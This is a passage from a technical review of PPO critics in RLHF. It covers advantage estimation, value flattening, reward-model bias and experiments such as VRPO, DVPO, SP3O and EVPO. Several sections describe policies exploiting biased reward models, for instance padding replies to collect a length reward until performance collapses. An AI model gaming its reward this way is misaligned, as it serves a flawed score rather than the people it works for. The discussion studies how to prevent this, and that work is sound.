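At λ = 1, the odd error happens to make this story discourage the cliché, and only an average over many stories would restore the push of +0.1 towards it. At λ = 0.95, the final error shrinks by 5% with each token as it passes back through the text, so less than 1% of it reaches the token that begins the cliché. That token therefore gets nearly the full +0.1 from this one story. The critic has absorbed the noise, as Zhu and colleagues say a strong value model should, but it has also identified the exact token that earned the biased reward. With a more accurate critic, the language model can therefore learn the bias more precisely and from fewer stories.

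This derivation assumes an ideal critic, though it agrees with an interpretation in Schulman, Moritz and colleagues' paper, which shows that an exact value function can turn an action's delayed effect on the reward into an immediate one. Trained critics are much less precise. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary PPO critic for mathematics correctly judged whether a stretch of reasoning had raised or lowered the chance of success only about half the time. A turn towards cliché might be just as hard to detect, but a bias towards lists or length could be easier, because those features are on the surface of the text.

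An inexact critic adds its own errors to the update. Suppose it hasn't learned to recognise the cliché and predicts 0.9 whichever direction the story takes. At λ = 0, the token that begins the cliché has an advantage of zero, so the policy isn't rewarded for choosing it. If the two directions differed in quality rather than bias, the same error would deprive the policy of a useful signal. If the critic instead overestimated the cliché at 1.2, the token's advantage would be 0.3, three times what the reward model's scores justify.

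A critic can therefore correct the average effect of a biased reward only when λ is below 1 and its forecast errors happen to oppose the bias. Ordinary squared-error training gives no reason to expect such errors, since it penalises every departure from the average score. Zhu and colleagues add auxiliary losses, computed with a frozen language model's output layer, and an information bottleneck, which limits how much of the text's detail the critic can use. Either addition could make the critic less sensitive to a bias but also less sensitive to quality, and only experiments can settle which effect is larger.

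Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, write that using an arbitrary value function introduces no additional bias. Their derivation removes the forecast made before the token, which the baseline proof covers. The forecasts made after the token remain in the final line, so avoiding bias still requires an accurate critic.

The best value of λ may be very close to 1. Venkatraman and colleagues compared λ = 1 with about 0.99989 on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, and the lower value earned clearly higher rewards. They chose it so that the first token of an 8,192-token response would still receive about 40% of the final signal. At λ = 0.95, a token only 100 places from the end receives 0.6%, so its update depends almost entirely on the critic's forecasts.

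### Starting the critic from the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project is a common precedent for starting the critic as a copy of the reward model, but they didn't test this against other starting points. Their ablation compared a critic with its own network to one that shared the policy's network. The separate critic led to higher reward, and they mention being able to start it from the reward model's weights as a further benefit.

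A critic that starts as a copy of a reward model makes poor forecasts at first, because it produces the same outputs. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the summarisation project with open models and examined the reward model's output at every token. Training had used only the output at the marker that ends a summary, so the earlier outputs were meaningless, and they were almost always negative. For one summary, the output was −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the end marker.

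Training then turns these outputs into forecasts of the final score. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues describe the trained critic as "effectively acting as a per-token RM", a reward model that scores every token. They used a λ of 0.95, so these per-token forecasts directly shaped the updates. Their description fits the algebra above, because the critic's forecasts spread the reward model's scores, including their biases, over the whole text.

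Studies disagree about whether starting the critic from the reward model helps. In an ablation in the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), a critic that started from the reward model had a higher loss for the first few iterations than one that started from the fine-tuned language model. After about 20 iterations it had a lower loss, and the policy earned higher rewards, meaning only higher scores from the reward model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that the two starting points converged to similar results.

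Yuan and colleagues found that starting the critic as a copy of the reward model was harmful for long mathematical reasoning. The copied critic gave low values to early tokens, because a reward model scores an unfinished answer like a bad one. Its values then rose along the text, which made the advantages of early tokens too high. The policy came to favour those tokens over later ones, and its answers got shorter. The reward came from an automatic checker that was unlikely to be biased towards any length, so Yuan and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to the critic.

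They fixed this by training the critic on the outputs of a frozen policy before the policy's own training began. They also set λ to 1 for the critic's targets and kept a lower value for the policy's advantages. Together the changes raised the score on a set of competition problems from 5.6 to 49.0. The warm-up removes the critic's errors in predicting the reward, and those errors were the whole problem here because the reward itself was correct. With a biased reward model, the same warm-up would teach the critic the bias before the policy started training.

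The starting point affects how quickly the critic learns the average scores, but not what those averages are. A critic copied from the reward model may learn that model's biases sooner, since it begins with the same internal features for detecting length or jargon. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

### Whether the critic adds any information

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* that standard PPO is needlessly indirect. They call fitting a reward model and then training a critic "informationally equivalent" to training a value model directly on the preference data, because developers collect no new feedback after fitting the reward model.

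Decoupled Value Policy Optimization trains one value model in advance, freezes it, and uses its outputs as the advantages. On three standard chat benchmarks, it matched or beat established methods, including PPO and GRPO, while using 30–40% less GPU memory than existing approaches.

The lemma behind the claim is narrower. It assumes that the reward model's error is small and that the value estimates from both routes are close to the true value. Under these assumptions, the difference between the two policy updates shrinks to zero as the errors do. The assumptions exclude a seriously biased reward model, so the lemma can't show what either route would do with one.

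The informal argument applies more widely, because the critic has no other evidence with which to correct the reward model's errors about readers' preferences. A critic in standard PPO does learn from the policy's latest samples how the policy tends to finish a text. This matters for forecasting, and Shan and colleagues found that even GPT-5 predicted a model's success poorly without enough information about that model. But knowing how the policy will finish a lighthouse story doesn't help the critic judge whether the reward model is right to prefer the clichéd ending.

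### Explained variance and its blind spot

Researchers commonly judge a critic by its explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that it predicts:

explained variance = 1 − variance of (return − prediction) ÷ variance of return

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and zero or less means the critic does no better than a constant. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that at λ = 1 the return minus the prediction is the advantage, so the measure directly shows how much the critic reduces variation in the advantages. *T1* uses it to track the effect of warming up the critic.

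The return in the formula comes from the reward model, so the measure doesn't separate quality from bias. The table compares three critics on the forecasts they make just after the earlier choice between the fresh and the clichéd story. Its figures come from the formula, first with no noise and then with noise that typically shifts a score by 0.1.

| Critic | Forecast for the fresh story | Forecast for the clichéd story | Explained variance, no noise | Explained variance, with noise |
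|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned the bias perfectly | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Predicts the same for both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicts true quality | 0.8 | 0.6 | −3 | −1.5 |

The critic that has learned the reward model's bias gets the best result, and the one that predicts true quality does worse than a constant prediction. Noise in the reward lowers the best achievable result, even though noise is the part of the error that averages out. A developer could therefore see a poor result because the reward is noisy, or a good one because its bias is easy to predict.

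This matters little for tasks with a reliable checker. Venkatraman and colleagues found that extra information raised the policy's reward most on the same tasks where it raised explained variance most, but the reward in those tasks meant a correct answer. For stories, a developer would have to compare the critic's forecasts with something other than the reward model, such as new ratings of finished stories.

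Zhu and colleagues measure a value model's accuracy and robustness partly by explained variance, computed against the observed return. They also measure prediction error against targets built partly from the critic's own predictions, and they describe such metrics as relative indicators rather than absolute benchmarks. This caution is justified, because a critic that corrected a biased reward would score worse on explained variance than one that reproduced the bias.

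## Experiments in which a critic steadied training on noisy rewards

Two papers from Fudan University and the phone maker Honor report that an improved critic kept training stable on rewards that ruined the policy under GRPO and, in one of the papers, under ordinary PPO too. In the first paper, Zhu, Dou and colleagues introduce VRPO. Their strongest claim is that developers should handle unreliable rewards in the critic rather than in the reward model. The critic's forecasts give the policy denser guidance than a single score, and if its internal features capture what the text means, they should be less sensitive to odd scores, which would make the advantages more reliable. They call such a critic an "active noise regulator".

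If these findings hold, developers could keep using a flawed reward model and improve the critic instead. The algebra of baselines partly allows this, because a critic can change the average update when λ is below 1.

### VRPO's two additions

An ordinary critic is a large network that can fit the oddities of individual scores. If a lighthouse story with a character called Edna happens to get a freakishly low score, the critic may start to forecast low scores for other stories about Ednas. VRPO changes the critic's loss to discourage this:

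critic loss = forecast error + w · information kept about the text + language losses

The middle term is the information bottleneck. The critic compresses the text so far into a list of numbers, adds random noise to them, and forecasts the return from only these noisy numbers. The loss penalises the critic, with weight w, for making the numbers differ from pure noise. Keeping a detail lowers the total loss if it improves forecasts for many texts, but usually not if it explains only a single odd score.

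By the same reasoning, the bottleneck should keep a bias towards length. Length takes very little information to represent, and if the reward model favours long texts, knowing a text's length improves the forecast in almost every case.

The language losses use a frozen output layer from a language model, which turns the critic's features into predictions of the next token. One loss penalises uncertain predictions, and the other penalises giving a low probability to the actual token. Both apply only to the tokens where the predictions are most uncertain or most wrong. Because the critic's features must keep representing language, training has less freedom to fit them to noisy scores. Neither loss provides evidence about which texts readers prefer.

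Zhu, Dou and colleagues also tested directly whether the advantages became more reliable. They asked GPT-4o to pick out the keywords in answers to mathematics and science questions, then counted how many were among the 20 tokens with the highest advantages. The measure is rough, and the share rose only slightly, from 24.0% with PPO to 26.8% with VRPO. It fell on two of the seven test sets.

### The phone-assistant experiment

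In the experiment most like RLHF, researchers trained an assistant that answers phone calls on a user's behalf. In one example, a currency-trading firm calls to confirm a trade, and the assistant explains that the user is unavailable and asks whether an analyst could advise. The researchers fitted a reward model to 36,000 labelled samples and trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on 80,000 more conversations. They tested the policy with GPT-4o playing the caller, and measured whether the assistant completed the task, whether it dealt with the details of the request, and how fluent and appropriate its replies were. The table shows the average of the three measures.

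| Stage of training | VRPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 85.87% | 85.87% | 85.87% |
| Best checkpoint during training | 88.13% | 88.17% | 83.63% |
| Step 750 | 85.33% | 52.40% | 39.10% |
| Step 1,000 | 83.77% | 48.07% | 36.27% |
| End | 83.80% | 40.13% | 36.17% |

The final gap of more than 40 points is too large to be due to chance in the test conversations. But VRPO finished about two points below its starting model. PPO's best checkpoint was as good as VRPO's, so a developer who tested PPO often and stopped in time would have lost nothing by using the ordinary critic. VRPO's benefit is that stopping late does much less damage. That could be valuable when training models to write stories, because testing each checkpoint would take thousands of new human ratings.

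VRPO's replies also stayed at an average length of 94 to 95, presumably in tokens, while those from PPO and GRPO grew much longer. Zhu, Dou and colleagues attribute most of the collapse to the policy exploiting a reward for length. The experiment is therefore mainly about a systematic error in the reward, although they call it noise.

This seems to conflict with the result that a baseline can't remove a bias from the reward, but there are at least two ways to reconcile them. PPO's critic may have made the length problem worse. In the plotted examples, PPO gave rising advantages to the later tokens of a correct answer, which would encourage longer answers even if the reward were unbiased. VRPO may have removed this extra error and left the reward model's own bias in place. Alternatively, VRPO's added losses may have made the critic less sensitive to length, so that with λ below 1 the policy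 got less credit for padding.

VRPO might also just have changed the policy more slowly, so that the policy had exploited the reward less by the end of training. VRPO's task completion rate rose from 72.1% to 75.9% by step 500, then fell to 68.9%, which looks like a milder version of PPO's rise and fall. Comparing the two methods at the same distance from the starting model, rather than at the same step, would show how much of the benefit came from slower change.

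### Predicting a range of returns

In *DVPO*, Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025) tried a different critic on the same phone-assistant dataset. Their method, distributional value modelling-based policy optimisation (DVPO), predicts a range of possible returns at each token instead of a single average. Three output heads each predict 200 points on the distribution, from the worst likely return to the best, and the method averages their predictions.

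Extra losses then narrow the bottom tenth of the range, to limit the effect of unreasonably low rewards, and keep the top tenth wide so that the policy continues to explore. Another loss penalises the critic only when its average forecast is too low. This design suits rewards that are sometimes unfairly low. A reward model that overrates long or clichéd stories gives some rewards that are too high, and keeping the top of the range wide would preserve that error.

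DVPO computes an advantage at each of the 200 points and trains the policy on their average. Because the advantage formula only adds and subtracts, this average equals the advantage computed from the average forecast. The policy therefore never receives the full range, and any benefit must come from better average forecasts, as with an ordinary critic.

Zhu, Xi and colleagues compared DVPO with several methods, including two without a critic, REINFORCE++ and Dr. GRPO. REINFORCE++ scales advantages over the whole batch of texts. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", keeps the group mean but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation or by the length of the text.

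| Method | Critic | Divides by group's standard deviation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVPO | Predicts a range | No | 86.79% |
| No reinforcement learning | None | No | 86.26% |
| PPO | Ordinary | No | 85.20% |
| REINFORCE++ | None | No | 83.85% |
| Dr. GRPO | None | No | 56.39% |
| GRPO | None | Yes | 28.75% |

The best method gained about half a point over not training. The test used 3,081 conversations, so chance could produce a difference of roughly that size. DVPO also scored below PPO in two of the five subject areas, healthcare (87.67% against 90.87%) and financial services (82.73% against 83.87%). The experiment is better evidence that DVPO avoided harm than that it learned anything useful from the reward.

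Changing the critic can also make results worse. The researchers tried a version of PPO with several value heads that always used the lowest of their predictions. Its training loss looked stable, but on unfamiliar tasks the trained model often wrote long, incoherent responses, and it broke the required format so badly that the researchers could not report its dialogue results.

### Why PPO collapsed in only one of the experiments

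Ordinary PPO ended at 40.13% in the VRPO paper and 85.20% in the DVPO paper, though both projects started from similar models and used the same dataset. The most likely reason is that the projects stopped training at different points. Zhu, Xi and colleagues say they compared models trained for "limited steps" because some methods deteriorate drastically with longer training. In the VRPO experiment, PPO rose above its starting score early on, then collapsed.

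The DVPO experiment also used less training data, 50,952 conversations rather than 80,000, and left out four subject areas to test how well the policy generalised to them. These differences may have changed how quickly the policy found ways to exploit the reward. GRPO's score of 28.75% is lower than any of its scores in the VRPO experiment, so stopping earlier can't be the only difference.

In the VRPO experiment, GRPO had already fallen to 48.10% by step 500, and at step 750 it was still 13 points behind PPO. An ordinary critic therefore seems to have delayed the collapse without preventing it. Nobody has shown what would happen to DVPO if it were trained for as long as VRPO.

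### The critic or the scaling

REINFORCE++ has no critic, yet it finished within 1.4 points of PPO and outscored it in three of the five subject areas. It was less consistent, and its healthcare score fell to 77.67%. Still, a critic isn't necessary to avoid a collapse on these rewards, so the gap between PPO and GRPO must have at least one other cause.

One candidate is how GRPO scales its advantages. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies division by the group's standard deviation, rather than the baseline, as the step that changes the training objective. Suppose a batch contains two groups of four lighthouse stories, one with widely spread scores and one with nearly tied scores.

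| Scores in the group | Best story's score minus group mean | Divided by group's standard deviation | Divided by batch's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4, 1.1, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.79 |
| 0.81, 0.80, 0.80, 0.79 | 0.01 | 1.41 | 0.03 |

GRPO's scaling gives trivial differences in reward as much weight as real ones. A difference of 0.01 is probably just error in the reward model, but it gets more weight than a difference of 0.6. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) warns that near-equal rewards make the advantage "explode". This slightly overstates the problem, because the advantage of the best of four stories can never exceed about 1.73.

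GRPO's scaling matters more for learned rewards than for right-or-wrong checks. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that with eight answers per group and rewards of 0 or 1, the scaling varies by a factor of at most 1.51 between groups. When the reward is instead the share of 40 people who named an item, an item named by one person can receive the same advantage as one named by all 40. In one run with such rewards, a Llama model drifted far from its starting point after about 850 steps. The paper describes this as a worst case, since another model trained normally with a control on length.

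PPO also usually scales its advantages over the whole batch, as Kang, Feng and colleagues note in *VIMPO* (2026), so a comparison between PPO and GRPO changes the scaling as well as the critic. Bereket and Leskovec separated these two changes in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025). They trained models to state the probability of a random yes-or-no outcome, rewarding each prediction with the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. An ideal model would learn the true probabilities.

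| Method | Calibration error, simulated outcomes | Calibration error, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

GRPO was badly overconfident and moved towards the most extreme predictions available. Removing its division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards fixed this without adding a critic. Without the division, methods that had no critic did as well as PPO.

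Dividing rewards by a group's standard deviation can encourage overconfident predictions. Suppose the true chance of "yes" is 80%, and half the predictions in a group are 80% while the other half are 90%. Compared with a prediction of 80%, a prediction of 90% earns 0.118 more when the outcome is "yes" and 0.693 less when it is "no". The average difference is 0.8 × 0.118 − 0.2 × 0.693 = −0.044, so training should discourage the 90% prediction. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss the same size. Because the gain occurs four times as often as the loss, training then encourages the 90% prediction.

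In that experiment, a fresh random outcome scored each group. A frozen reward model has no such randomness, so this exact mechanism can't explain GRPO's collapse on phone calls. The division also isn't the whole cause. Dr. GRPO drops it, along with the division by length, and averaged 56.39% compared with GRPO's 28.75%, but that is still about 30 points below the starting model. REINFORCE++ differs from Dr. GRPO in its batch-wide scaling and in how it applies the drift penalty, and either difference could account for the rest.

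GRPO doesn't always collapse on a learned reward. Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on general requests, using a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to about 700,000 comparisons. Under GRPO, the reward rose quickly and the policy drifted further from its starting point than under REINFORCE++, which they interpret as a sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model. However, the two methods scored 46.8 and 46.7 on a standard chat benchmark, and GRPO's responses were only 3% longer, so the drift did no measurable harm in this run.

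### Noisy labels in mathematics

Both Fudan projects also trained models on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. They sampled five answers to each problem from the model, treated the most common one as correct, and discarded problems with too little agreement. A wrong label made this way is usually the model's most common mistake on that problem, and training rewards that mistake every time it appears, so such errors are closer to a bias than to random flips.

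A critic did seem to help the weaker of two models. Its average score on four tests started at 37.4% and ended at 21.6% with GRPO, 33.9% with PPO and 41.4% with VRPO. But a variant of GRPO that discourages long responses reached 39.8% without a critic, so GRPO may have done badly mostly because it didn't control length.

With a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, PPO with an ordinary critic scored 58.4%, the same as the untrained model, while GRPO, REINFORCE++ and Dr. GRPO scored between 59.3% and 61.6%. DVPO reached 66.5%, which is the best evidence in either paper for redesigning the critic. About five of its eight points over PPO come from a single competition with 30 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

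Zhu, Dou and colleagues also removed VRPO's two additions one at a time, this time training on the test problems themselves with majority-vote labels.

| Method | Average on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 37.4% |
| VRPO with only the bottleneck | 38.5% |
| VRPO with only the language losses | 39.3% |
| PPO | 39.5% |
| GRPO | 40.3% |
| Full VRPO | 42.4% |

They point out that each addition alone improved on the starting model, and conclude that the two work better together. But ordinary PPO did at least as well as either addition alone, and GRPO did better, so the results don't show that either addition helps by itself. The full method's results seem repeatable, since the average varied by less than half a point between random seeds in a separate check with Qwen3-8B.

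### VIMPO and flipped rewards

Kang and colleagues tested random errors more directly by flipping 25% of the right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics training. Their method, VIMPO, has no separate critic. It gets a value for each token from the policy itself:

token's value = β · log(policy's probability ÷ starting model's probability) − β · (average of that log-ratio over all possible next tokens)

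One loss trains the policy so that these values, summed over an answer, equal the answer's reward minus the group mean. A second, PPO-style update then uses the values as advantages. Tokens at a step where the answer goes wrong can therefore get a lower value than the rest, whereas GRPO gives every token in the answer the same advantage.

After 200 training steps with flipped rewards, VIMPO averaged 35.9% on four mathematics tests, compared with 32.2% for GRPO. With correct rewards and full training, VIMPO averaged 39.5% and GRPO 37.4%. Kang and colleagues suggest that VIMPO is less sensitive to wrong rewards because its second update depends on the policy's probabilities instead of being directly proportional to each reward.

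This is plausible but incomplete, because the first loss also changes the policy and does use each flipped reward. That loss fits many rewards at once, though, so random flips can partly average out.

VIMPO's larger lead under noise doesn't show that it resists noise especially well, because it also learned faster with correct rewards, so a comparison at step 200 favours it either way. The GRPO runs had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, while VIMPO defines its values relative to that model, and defining them this way may itself limit the damage from wrong rewards. Kang and colleagues ran each experiment with one random seed and didn't compare VIMPO with PPO. Their result supports assigning credit token by token, and a trained critic is only one way to do that.

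Randomly flipped rewards can also be corrected without estimating a value for each token. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates how often the reward is wrong in each direction and adjusts the update to compensate. When the rewards came from real reward models instead of exact checks, the correction raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in code.

### Shared bias, stories and summaries

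None of these experiments trained a model to write stories or summaries. The quality of a phone assistant's conversation is partly a matter of taste, but the assistant also has a task that it either completes or doesn't. The completion rate therefore showed that performance had worsened as PPO's replies grew longer. There is no comparable measure for a story that has grown too long.

GPT-4o acted as both caller and judge, which adds a further difficulty. Zhu, Xi and colleagues compared its scores with those of human annotators on 1,110 conversations. For fluency and appropriateness, GPT-4o gave an average of 4.505 out of 5 and the annotators gave 4.526. Similar averages don't show that the two agreed on individual conversations, and they don't rule out a shared preference. This hardly matters for phone calls, because such a preference would not produce a fall of 45 points. For stories, the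 differences between methods would probably be smaller, and a shared preference could determine which method scores best.

Flipped rewards also simulate rater bias poorly. The experiments with faulty arithmetic checkers showed that a method's ability to cope with random errors is little guide to how it would handle a reward that consistently favours some feature of a text. The phone-assistant reward model did favour length, but the experiment doesn't show whether it learned this from its raters. Zhu, Xi and colleagues themselves warn that "mis-specified supervision" can still degrade DVPO.

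A direct test would start with story comparisons that contain a known bias, such as a preference for the more clichéd of two equally good stories. Researchers could train a reward model on these comparisons, then use it to train policies with an ordinary critic, VRPO's critic and no critic, keeping the scaling and drift limit the same. Readers chosen because they don't share that bias would then compare the stories. If VRPO's critic only reduces the effect of noise, the policy trained with it should write stories as clichéd as the others do at the same distance from the starting model.

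## How the critic itself can flatten or distort the signal

A critic that predicts the reward perfectly passes on any bias in the reward. Real critics also make prediction errors, and in 2026 several research groups measured these errors and traced some of their effects on the policy.

### Value flattening

In September 2026, Li and colleagues tested whether a critic's forecasts rise and fall at the right places within an answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with PPO, cut 64 answers at 19 evenly spaced points each, and had the policy finish the answer 128 to 256 times from every point. The share of correct endings estimates the true value at that point, which is the average reward the policy would go on to earn. In many answers this share changed sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's forecast barely moved or moved the other way. Li and colleagues call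 this value flattening.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, the policy correctly worked out that sin²x is 0 when a is 0, then wrongly concluded that x = 0 was the only solution. The probability of a correct final answer fell by 0.992, but the critic's estimate of it rose by 0.036. Across many answers, the critic's accuracy at judging whether this probability had risen or fallen was close to chance early in training, at 50.3%, and dropped to 45.9% by the end.

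Critics are much better at telling prompts apart than at telling apart points within an answer. *S3AC* (2026) found that the critic's forecast at the start of an answer tracked how often a 35-billion-parameter policy succeeded on that prompt. Li and colleagues' critic also got better during training at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, even as its forecasts varied less within each answer. A flattened critic therefore sets a baseline for each prompt, roughly as a group mean does.

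### Why the loss can favour flat forecasts

When every token has the same target, as it does when the critic learns only from the final reward, the loss for one answer splits into two parts:

average of (forecast − reward)² = (mean forecast − reward)² + variance of the forecasts

Suppose a four-token answer earns a reward of 1, and the critic's forecasts are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean forecast is 0.5, so its squared distance from the reward is 0.25. The variance of the forecasts adds 0.05, which brings the loss to 0.30. A forecast of 0.5 at every token would have a lower loss, 0.25, even if the answer was improving as it went along.

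But that comparison holds the mean forecast fixed, and better forecasts usually change the mean too. For example, if the first token of a two-token answer determines whether it is correct, and half of the answers are correct, the true value is 0.5 before the first token and either 1 or 0 before the second.

| Forecasts | Error of the mean forecast | Variance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
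| True values | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

The true values have the lower loss despite the variance penalty, as they always do on average with unlimited data. So the loss alone can't explain flattening, which must also depend on how the critic learns from limited data.

Similarity between neighbouring positions is a likely cause. The text before token 501 has only one more token than the text before token 500, so the critic represents the two almost identically, and a training step that changes the forecast at one position changes the forecast at the other in nearly the same way. Li and colleagues found that the gradients at nearby positions were closely aligned, and less aligned at distant ones. An answer of several thousand tokens therefore gives the critic several thousand copies of one reward, but little independent evidence about where the answer went right or wrong.

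The same pattern appeared in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes, and where the forecasts could be compared with the true values. As the grid grew and the training stayed the same, the forecasts became smoother and less accurate.

### Training the critic at a few positions

Li and colleagues' remedy, SP³O, applies the critic's loss only at the points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through an answer, and also at 95% if the answer has at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still makes a forecast at every token. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

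| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.95% | 23.58% |
| PPO | 37.60% | 48.50% |
| GRPO | 39.26% | 47.91% |
| SP³O | 45.57% | 50.51% |

The critic also tracked changes within an answer more closely than the repeated continuations did. Its squared error was 36%, 11% and 21% lower at the three positions. Those are the positions where SP³O trains the critic, so the figures don't measure how accurate its forecasts are elsewhere.

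The reason for the gain is less certain. Three randomly placed positions gave an accuracy of 36.59%, slightly below ordinary PPO, although they limit the variance penalty to three forecasts just as the fixed positions do. Li and colleagues infer from this that spacing matters, since random positions can fall close together. But three uniformly random positions would all be at least 5% of the answer's length apart (400 tokens in an 8,000-token answer) about 73% of the time. Reliable coverage of the end of each answer may also matter. Without the fourth position, accuracy was 44.10%, and the rate of repetitive output rose from 1.12% to 18.33%.

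Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that better tracking explains only part of such gains. Their redesigned critic treats each token as adding to or subtracting from a running total. With the policy held fixed, it got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. Yet it raised the policy's average score by 7.0 points over PPO on one model and 8.4 on another. Its forecasts were also closer to the true values overall, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

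### A story that turns on one late sentence

Li and colleagues trained with λ at 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline. A flat critic therefore makes the update from each batch noisier but doesn't change the average update. At lower values of λ, a flat critic can remove most of the signal.

Suppose a lighthouse story is merely competent until a sentence near the end reveals that the keeper has been signalling to a ship that sank years ago. The story scores 1.8 with that sentence and 0.6 with a duller one. The policy writes each version half the time, and for simplicity a single token, 100 tokens before the last one, determines which version it writes. For the better version, an accurate critic forecasts 1.2 up to that token and 1.8 after it, while a flat critic forecasts 1.2 throughout. The table applies the advantage formula to this version.

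| Token | Accurate critic, λ = 0.95 | Flat critic, λ = 0.95 | Flat critic, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens before the decisive one | 0.046 | 0.0003 | 0.6 |
| The decisive token | 0.6 | 0.004 | 0.6 |
| 50 tokens after it | 0 | 0.046 | 0.6 |
| Last token | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

At λ = 0.95, the flat critic gives nearly all the credit to the story's last few words. Endings of the same length get the same bonus whatever they contain, so over many stories this credit mostly cancels and the policy learns little from it. The decisive token gets less than 1% of the credit it should, so the policy hardly learns to write the revelation. At λ = 1, that token gets full credit, but so does every other token, as with a group mean.

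This example extends results from mathematics to fiction, and critics may flatten the signal more or less on stories than they do on mathematics. Researchers could test this without new human ratings by having the policy finish a half-written story many times, scoring the endings with the reward model, and comparing the average score with the critic's prediction.

### When a critic adds more noise than it removes

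In April 2026, Pan and colleagues worked out when a critic is a worse baseline than a simple average. They treat the return as the true value plus sampling noise, and the critic's forecast as the true value plus an error. Three variances then matter:

- P_A is the variance of the critic's error.
- P_B is the variance of the true values among the texts being compared. Pan and colleagues call this the state signal, and an average misses all of it.
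- R is the variance of the sampling noise, which no baseline can predict.

If the critic's error is independent of the sampling noise, the variances add:

variance of return = P_B + R

variance of (return − forecast) = P_A + R

explained variance = 1 − (P_A + R) ÷ (P_B + R) = (P_B − P_A) ÷ (P_B + R)

The denominator is always positive, so explained variance is positive only when the critic's error is smaller than the state signal. Suppose the critic's error, P_A, is 0.04, the state signal, P_B, is 0.02, and R is 0.10. The explained variance is −0.02 ÷ 0.12, or about −0.17. The advantages have a variance of 0.14 with the critic and 0.12 with the group mean, so the group mean is the better baseline. A perfectly flat critic has an explained variance of zero because it misses all the variation in true value, which makes its error equal to the state signal.

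The independence assumption is reasonable if the critic makes its forecasts before it trains on the same texts. If it trains first, its errors will be correlated with the noise in the returns, and the explained variance will look too high.

The formula also treats the average as exact, which matters in small groups. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that when half of the answers are correct, the leave-one-out mean has a standard error of 0.19 with eight answers and 0.13 with 16. In the example above, this sampling error raises the variance of the advantages from 0.12 to about 0.137 with eight texts and to 0.16 with four. With four texts, the critic would be the better baseline even though its explained variance is negative.

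Explained variance also ignores any constant error, although such an error makes the updates noisier. If a critic forecasts 0.7 for answers that succeed half the time, failures get an advantage of −0.7 and successes only +0.3. *Start Classifying* (2026) found that an ordinary critic was overconfident about partial answers that were likely to fail, which made its advantages lopsided in this way. Training the critic to predict probabilities over a range of possible returns, and using the expected return as its forecast, raised accuracy on five mathematics tests from 15.88% to 18.74%.

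### Switching between the critic and the group mean

Pan and colleagues' method, EVPO, calculates the critic's explained variance at each training step among several attempts at the same prompt. If the explained variance is above zero, EVPO uses the critic as the baseline; otherwise it uses the group mean. Using the same prompt matters because a critic that tracks only prompt difficulty can have high explained variance across different prompts yet add no information beyond the group mean.

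To test whether a bad critic causes bad training, Pan and colleagues trained a policy on FrozenLake until it stopped improving, then added random noise to the critic's predictions and continued training. Performance fell steadily as the noise grew, and training collapsed at the highest level. This is good evidence that the critic's errors cause harm, but not that the harm begins when explained variance reaches zero. True values averaged about 0.5, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, 1, 3 or 10. Even a standard deviation of 1 would push explained variance below −2.

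Pan and colleagues found that learning was faster and steadier when they replaced the critic with the average for the first 25 or 50 steps, and also when they trained the critic for 200 steps before the policy. They tested switching thresholds of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and zero worked best.

The main comparison covered four tasks. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing a box onto a target, and in WebShop an agent finds and buys a product that matches a description. The table shows each method's best success rate during training.

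| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31.4% | 15.6% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake | 61.1% | 23.4% | 68.4% |
| WebShop | 25.2% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
| Mathematics | 37.3% | 37.9% | 41.6% |

EVPO came first on all four tasks, but each test had only 32 prompts, so its lead in mathematics could be partly chance. The large gain on Sokoban is more convincing. PPO's explained variance stayed low there for about the first 150 steps, when switching should help most. EVPO doesn't save memory, because it keeps training the critic even while it uses the average.

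### Prompts with noisy returns

A critic can also learn unevenly from different prompts. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, showed that prompts whose returns vary widely can dominate its updates. For a given prompt, the average squared size of the gradient in the critic's last layer is proportional to:

(forecast − average return)² + variance of return

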